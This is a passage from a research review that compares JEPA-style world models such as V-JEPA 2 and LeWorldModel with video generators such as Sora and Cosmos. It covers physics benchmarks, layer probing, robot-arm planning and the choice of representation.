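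On Physics-IQ with clearer prompts and cleaned-up films, Grok Imagine Video came first among six generators with 34.8 out of 100. HunyuanVideo 1.5 got 33.4, Wan 2.2 got 32.2 and Sora 2 got 26.5. With the old prompts, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 in October 2025 but only 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues observed a lot of unwanted camera movement in the later videos, which lowers the score even if every object behaves correctly. So Physics-IQ partly measures whether a generator follows instructions.

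A score of 35 shows that current generators are poor at predicting what will happen in a particular scene, which is what a planner needs. It doesn't measure how much physics the model gets right, because the test also penalises outcomes that obey physics but differ from the film.

In 2024, Kang and colleagues used simple simulated mechanics to study whether size alone will fix this. Garrido and colleagues cite that work as evidence that physics was still difficult for the best models of the time. The trend in *LikePhys* suggests that scale helps, but the best model it tested still made the wrong choice in more than 40% of comparisons.

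Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) is more optimistic. It tests the video generator Veo 3 on visual tasks the model wasn't trained for, using only prompts, and compares it with Veo 2 to show how fast such models improve. The paper argues that video models could become general tools for vision, as language models did for text. This evidence is hard to apply to LeCun's claim because a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it. The paper treats the two as one system and acknowledges that the language model probably solved some of the tasks.

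### Using V-JEPA to judge generated video

Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), co-written by Nicolas Ballas of the V-JEPA team, gives generated clips a higher reward the less they surprise V-JEPA 2. *VR-JEPA* (2026) explains that this reward can be used to pick the best of several finished clips or to guide the generator while it removes noise. *PhysForce* (2026), which trains a generator with a similar reward, reports that such rewards improve Physics-IQ scores and make videos look more plausible to people. It also reports that they work better than rewards based on pixel reconstruction or on a vision-language model's assessment.

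This is good evidence that V-JEPA 2 has learned something useful about how things move. It is also some evidence in favour of the generators, because choosing among finished clips can only find physics that the generator could already produce.

V-JEPA 2 would have rewarded the sphere that fell through the platform, which is a reason for caution. As safeguards, *PhysForce* measures surprise only in the parts of the picture where something relevant changes, so a still background can't dominate the reward, and it filters out clips that are static, overactive or visually degraded. Without the filter, a generator could learn to make bad videos that still get rewarded.

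### Does the training objective explain the difference?

It is unclear whether V-JEPA leads on the surprise test because it predicts representations, as LeCun believes. Garrido and colleagues varied the masking, the training videos and the size of the network, and V-JEPA stayed above chance. They credit this to prediction in representation space, but all of these versions predicted representations. The comparison with pixel prediction relied on VideoMAEv2, which was trained on different data, so the data could also explain V-JEPA's lead.

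The surprise test may also underestimate what a model like VideoMAEv2 has learned. Like the white ball that covers only 16 pixels, a small object that vanishes adds very little to the pixel error, even if the network represents the object internally. Researchers can check for this with a frozen evaluation like Meta's, in which the small classifier, called a probe, has to separate possible from impossible clips.

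In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used probes at every layer to test whether models separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys. Several of them work at Meta, and Garrido, Balestriero and Rabbat have all published with LeCun. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in the early layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump at about the same depth. So a network trained only on pixels had learned to separate possible from impossible events, even though its prediction error was a poor guide on the same benchmark. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 showed the jump, but smaller versions of VideoMAEv2 did not show it reliably.

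Joseph and colleagues also found that probes could read an object's speed from the networks' earliest layers, but its direction only after the jump. In V-JEPA 2, direction was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. These dimensions overlapped with the ones that separate possible from impossible clips no more than random dimensions would. A physics engine uses one short list of positions and velocities for everything, whereas V-JEPA 2 seems to have separate, high-dimensional representations for different tasks. But LeCun's argument only requires that these representations be good enough to predict with.

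A University of Amsterdam team with no authors from Meta also found no clear winner. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on V-JEPA models, VideoMAE models and the diffusion generator LTX-Video. On IntPhys 2, they counted a set of four clips as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this standard one time in six. With the strongest type of probe, VideoMAE got 73.9 per cent, V-JEPA 2 got 66.0 and LTX-Video 48.4. On a second benchmark, built from pairs of nearly identical clips, V-JEPA got 95.0 per cent, VideoMAE 91.9 and LTX-Video 83.0.

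These scores are much higher than those on the surprise test because the probes learn from labelled examples. They are noisy, since the IntPhys 2 test used only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's result had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points between training runs. Still, the generator came last on both benchmarks with this probe, and the pixel-reconstructing encoder was competitive with the other models. The training data differed between the models, so Punzo and colleagues don't attribute the differences in score to the training objective.

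Google DeepMind's *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) also challenges LeCun's argument. It trained seven masked autoencoders, ranging from 20 million to 22 billion parameters, to reconstruct pixels, and found that they kept getting better at tasks involving geometry and motion as they grew. LeCun had dismissed the features that masked autoencoders learn as poor, which was fair for recognising what is in an image but seems wrong for tracking how things move, at least in large models. This fits with Joseph and colleagues' finding that only the largest version of VideoMAEv2 reliably picked up the physics.

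But the scale of the training data also suggests that LeCun is right about waste. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), the training set for these models contained 170 million web videos, while V-JEPA learned to spot vanishing objects from 128 hours of different footage. The tasks are too different to compare the models' efficiency directly. A proper test would train the same network twice on the same videos, once to predict pixels and once to predict representations, and then give both versions the same physics probes. Scardecchia and Yang's comparison of video compressors came close, but they measured errors in predicted robot videos and didn't test for impossible events.

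## Which kind of model is better for planning and control

LeCun's complaint about Sora concerned modelling the world "for action", so robots and games test it more directly than clips of impossible events do. A planner of the kind LeCun describes searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It starts with a batch of random sequences, keeps the best few, generates a new batch similar to those, and repeats the process for several rounds. Then it carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. This search, called the cross-entropy method, can call the model thousands of times for a single movement. A slow model can therefore make the planner less successful, because the planner has time to consider fewer sequences.

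### A robot arm with V-JEPA 2 and with Cosmos

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on a real robot arm. They froze an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video and added a predictor with 300 million parameters, which they trained on under 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures and had no labels identifying the task.

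The team then ran the model on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. Given a picture of the goal, the arm reached the right position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. Octo is a policy, a network that outputs actions directly, without planning. It was trained to imitate demonstrations, and it succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box.

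To compare against video generation, the team adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter latent diffusion model, to the same robot recordings. The table gives the results from one lab, with ten trials per task.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences per round | 80 | 800 |
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
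| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Both planners ran ten rounds and looked one action ahead. Cosmos therefore needed about 0.3 seconds for each option it considered, 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2, which needed about 0.002 seconds. That is strong evidence that planning with this generator was wasteful, but the decoder probably didn't cause the delay. The planner compared Cosmos's predictions with the goal in compressed form, so it didn't need to turn them into pixels. V-JEPA 2's speed probably doesn't come from a compact representation either, since it uses 16 × 16 × 1408 = 360,448 numbers per frame, more than the 196,608 in the frame itself. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of Cosmos and the repeated steps that diffusion needs for each prediction.

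The success rates are harder to interpret. The planner could evaluate only a tenth as many options with Cosmos, and ten trials per task is very few. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had worked out how to do it well. The robot still reached the right position in eight of ten trials, which is hard to reconcile with "doomed to failure", at least for simple movements. But a complete pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would have taken more than an hour.

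For pick-and-place, the V-JEPA 2 researchers also gave the planner pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

### Smaller models and longer plans

LeCun and his colleagues have since built a much smaller model, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). This JEPA has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It reduces each frame to 192 numbers, uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, and completes a plan in under a second.

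The headline figure, planning up to 48 times faster, compares two models that both predict representations. The slower one, DINO-WM, takes longer because it describes each frame with about 200 times as many tokens. The speedup therefore shows the value of a compact representation, but it doesn't measure how much computation generating video takes.

LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position (a task called Push-T) and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions and also lost on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg works badly in the two-room environment because it spreads the representation over many dimensions when the environment has only a few. They also acknowledge that the model can plan only a short way ahead and needs recordings that cover the relevant situations and include the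 actions taken.

Planning many steps ahead is a problem for the whole approach. Cui and colleagues derived a bound on planning error for JEPAs that grows in proportion to the number of steps, even if the world contains no chance events. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search problem by training a policy together with the world model, so that the planner starts from actions the policy suggests instead of random ones. The model has about 17 million parameters and averaged 93.5 per cent success on ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. It also produced 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.62. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2 per cent success on four tasks, compared with 10.9 per cent. Some of the gain may come from a better representation, since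 learning to act also shapes the encoder. None of the four systems in the planning comparison generated video.

*La-JEPA* (November 2026) also compares JEPAs mainly with each other. It reports success rates of 95.2 per cent in ordinary scenes and 56.5 per cent in randomised ones across 20 simulated tasks, which are 15.3 and 19.6 points higher than those of an earlier JEPA-based policy. On another benchmark, all three sizes of La-JEPA beat a JEPA-based system with 10.4 billion parameters. These results show that JEPAs are becoming better robot controllers and need less computing power, but they can't show whether a pixel-generating model would do worse.

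A team at NVIDIA, which also makes Cosmos, compared the two approaches in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026). Its model is also called LeWAM but is a different system. Visual distractions affected the model's JEPA representation far less than that of a model trained on reconstruction. When the JEPA model acted directly, though, it only matched an ordinary policy trained on the same encoder. The team also found that a planner can exploit a model's mistakes by choosing actions whose predicted results are better than the real ones would be. More search can then make a plan worse, so a model that is fast enough to allow more search isn't automatically better.

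### Four encoders with the same planner

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) makes it easier to isolate the effect of the training objective. The study used four frozen encoders of similar size and gave each the same planner and the same kind of predictor, with about 3.2 million parameters. The encoders were V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, which was trained to reconstruct pixels, and VideoPrism, which was trained to match videos to text and fill in masked parts.

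The researchers trained the predictors on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and closing a door, then tested them on clean images and on images degraded by noise, snow or missing patches. They also tested them on a new task, opening a window. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

| Encoder | Clean images (of 60) | Degraded images (of 180) | New task (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 59 | 83 | 35 |
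| V-JEPA 2 | 58 | 40 | 34 |
| VideoPrism | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

To check whether the planner was using the predictions, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a random one and left everything else unchanged. With V-JEPA 2 and clean images, the planner still closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts, so that task hardly needed a world model. But it never opened the drawer, which it had done in all 30 attempts with the trained predictor. V-JEPA 2.1's success at closing the door in snow also fell, from 28 of 30 to zero. Those 28 were its only successes in snow, so it never opened the drawer there even with the trained predictor. V-JEPA 2.1 has a large lead on degraded images, but its robustness depends heavily on how precise the task is.

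The encoders differed in the same way on recognition tests. With half the patches of each video missing, V-JEPA 2.1 correctly identified 46.1 per cent of actions in Something-Something v2, while VideoPrism identified 2.7 per cent. VideoPrism's representations still had a similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact videos, but stability doesn't help if a representation has lost the information that distinguishes one action from another. On a second dataset, of kitchen activities, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 61.1 per cent under the same conditions and VideoMAEv2 scored 8.8.

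Errors in predicted object positions don't fully explain the difference in planning. At the planner's horizon of five steps, the positions decoded from the predictions were off by 19.2 millimetres for V-JEPA 2.1 and 22.3 for VideoMAEv2. That gap seems too small to explain the drop from 59 successes to 21. However, the planner measures distance between whole representations, not decoded positions, and texture and lighting may dominate that distance for VideoMAEv2. If so, the pixel-trained encoder encodes roughly where the drawer is but gives the planner a poor measure of progress.

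This is the best evidence in this section that predicting representations helps a planner succeed, since the predictors were all the same size and the planner had the same search budget with each. But the encoders differed in pretraining data, image resolution and clip length. The planner also followed intermediate pictures from expert demonstrations, so the success rates would probably be lower with only a picture of the goal. VideoMAEv2 isn't a diffusion generator like Sora, so its failure doesn't show that Sora's successors would fail.

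### Learning and testing inside generated video

A generator can also help train a policy that acts without a search. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to reach diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play. Its policy practised inside a world model that generates video of the game. Maes and colleagues explain that in systems of this kind, the policy no longer needs the world model after training. Because the video is generated during training, the policy wouldn't need the four minutes per movement that Cosmos did.

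Dreamer 4 is a counterexample to LeCun's claim that modelling the world by generating pixels is "doomed to failure", at least for games. It is weaker evidence about real scenes, because a game has a limited set of blocks and rules. Dreamer 4's policy also trains mostly in a compressed representation, which is closer to Xing's position than to a defence of predicting raw pixels. Many generative world models need recordings that include rewards, whereas LeWorldModel needs only images and actions.

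In *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey of work up to December 2025, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe how video generators are used in robotics to produce training data, simulate practice, test policies and plan. They argue that generators can model cloth and other soft objects for which conventional simulators need crude simplifications. They also report that generators often fail to follow instructions and are expensive to train and run.

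Testing robot policies is a natural use for models that generate pixels. Many policies take camera images as input, so a simulator has to produce images to test them, which a JEPA without a decoder can't do. Speed matters less here than in planning, because no robot has to pause while the model runs. The alternative to simulation is paying people to set up real robots and reset the scene after every attempt.

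Some newer policies are built on video generators. Fu and colleagues describe two of them. DreamZero predicts future video and actions together. Fast-WAM also learns from video prediction, but it skips generating the video when it acts, which helps when a robot needs a quick decision. A design like this is partly consistent with LeCun's argument that generating pixels wastes computation, though it still uses video prediction for learning.

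### Which representation should a generator use?

A diffusion model can work on either V-JEPA's representations or compressed pixels. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested what difference the choice makes. They trained diffusion world models on the same recordings of a real robot, using three encoders trained for reconstruction and three "semantic" ones trained to represent content (V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2). Two of the four researchers had also worked on V-JEPA 2.

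In the planning test, the model received the start and end of a real movement, and a search had to recover the robot's actions. Over four steps, V-JEPA 2.1 had an error of 0.424, while the reconstruction-trained encoders had errors between 0.543 and 0.661. Compressing V-JEPA 2.1's representation from 1,024 numbers per image patch to 96 raised its error to 0.548, slightly above the best reconstruction-trained encoder's 0.543.

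The researchers also ran a robot policy inside each model and had two vision-language models judge the generated videos. The policy succeeded in 17 to 24 per cent of attempts with the reconstruction-trained encoders and 21 to 36 per cent with the semantic ones. This result needs more caution, because a simulator that makes tasks too easy would also raise the success rate. A good test environment should reproduce the policy's real success rate. The gap in policy success narrowed with larger models, but the planning gap remained.

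The planning result supports LeCun's view of what a model should represent. It is evidence about planning success more than computation, because the researchers kept the core of the model the same. It doesn't support his advice to abandon generative models, since every model in the study was a diffusion model whose predictions could still be decoded into video.

*Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, seems to contradict it. The researchers also trained diffusion models on different representations and used them to plan on Push-T. The model with a reconstruction-trained encoder reached the goal in 25 per cent of attempts. Those with Web-DINO and V-JEPA 2.1 never did, even with more search.

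Huang and colleagues traced the failure to models that ignored their actions. They gave each model the correct actions, no movement, or random actions, and measured how far its prediction ended up from the goal:

| Encoder | Starting frame | Correct actions | No movement | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction-trained | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.206 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

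The distances are comparable only within a row. A planner can't choose between actions if the model predicts the same outcome for all of them. In the V-JEPA row, the predictions also ended up almost three times as far from the goal as the starting frame was, so a model that predicted no change would have done better.

The training recipe is a likely reason for the *Nano World Models* result. The V-JEPA representation had 262,144 numbers per frame, 64 times as many as the reconstruction-trained one. Nilaksh and colleagues adjusted the noise schedule for such large representations and widened the last part of the network when they didn't compress the representations, whereas Huang and colleagues used the same training settings for all three encoders. LeWorldModel, which doesn't use diffusion, plans successfully on Push-T with a far smaller representation. The *Nano World Models* result therefore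 shows that a good encoder doesn't guarantee a usable world model, but it isn't much evidence against JEPAs.

### Motion that a single frame can't show

Another objection is that a JEPA's prediction target may leave out velocity. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that LeWorldModel is trained to predict the representation of a single frame, and they prove that such a representation can't contain velocity unless position already determines it. A goal picture has the same limitation, because it looks the same whether the system stops at the goal or races through it.

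Simple linear probes recovered position almost perfectly from the four released LeWorldModel networks but did no better than chance on velocity, even with three consecutive frames. The three-frame result is surprising, since two positions are enough to work out a velocity. Presumably the errors in each position were larger than the movement between frames.

The researchers then gave a model two identical starting frames, but with the objects moving in opposite directions. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's predictions for the two cases barely differed, although the real outcomes were more than 230 pixels apart. The test was harsh because LeWorldModel had not been trained on objects that coast. Friction in the standard version of Push-T is so strong that nothing coasts, and the researchers turned it off only for the test.

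The proposed fix, TI-JEPA, adds a separate motion representation computed from the differences between frames. In a task that required stopping at a goal, it ended 55 per cent closer to the goal than the baseline with a pendulum and 64 per cent closer with a pole balanced on a cart. However, the baseline received only the current frame. In an earlier comparison, the baseline received three frames, as LeWorldModel's predictor does, and TI-JEPA had no advantage. Zhang and colleagues explain that the extra frames supplied the missing information.

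A model trained to draw one future frame has the same weakness, because the proof covers any encoder, including one that copies the frame. The weakness is therefore not a reason to prefer generating pixels. It also doesn't undermine the robot results. V-JEPA 2's planner encodes each frame separately too, but the arm finishes one movement before it starts the next, and a cup standing on a table isn't moving. Catching a ball would be a much harder test, because the planner would need the ball's velocity.
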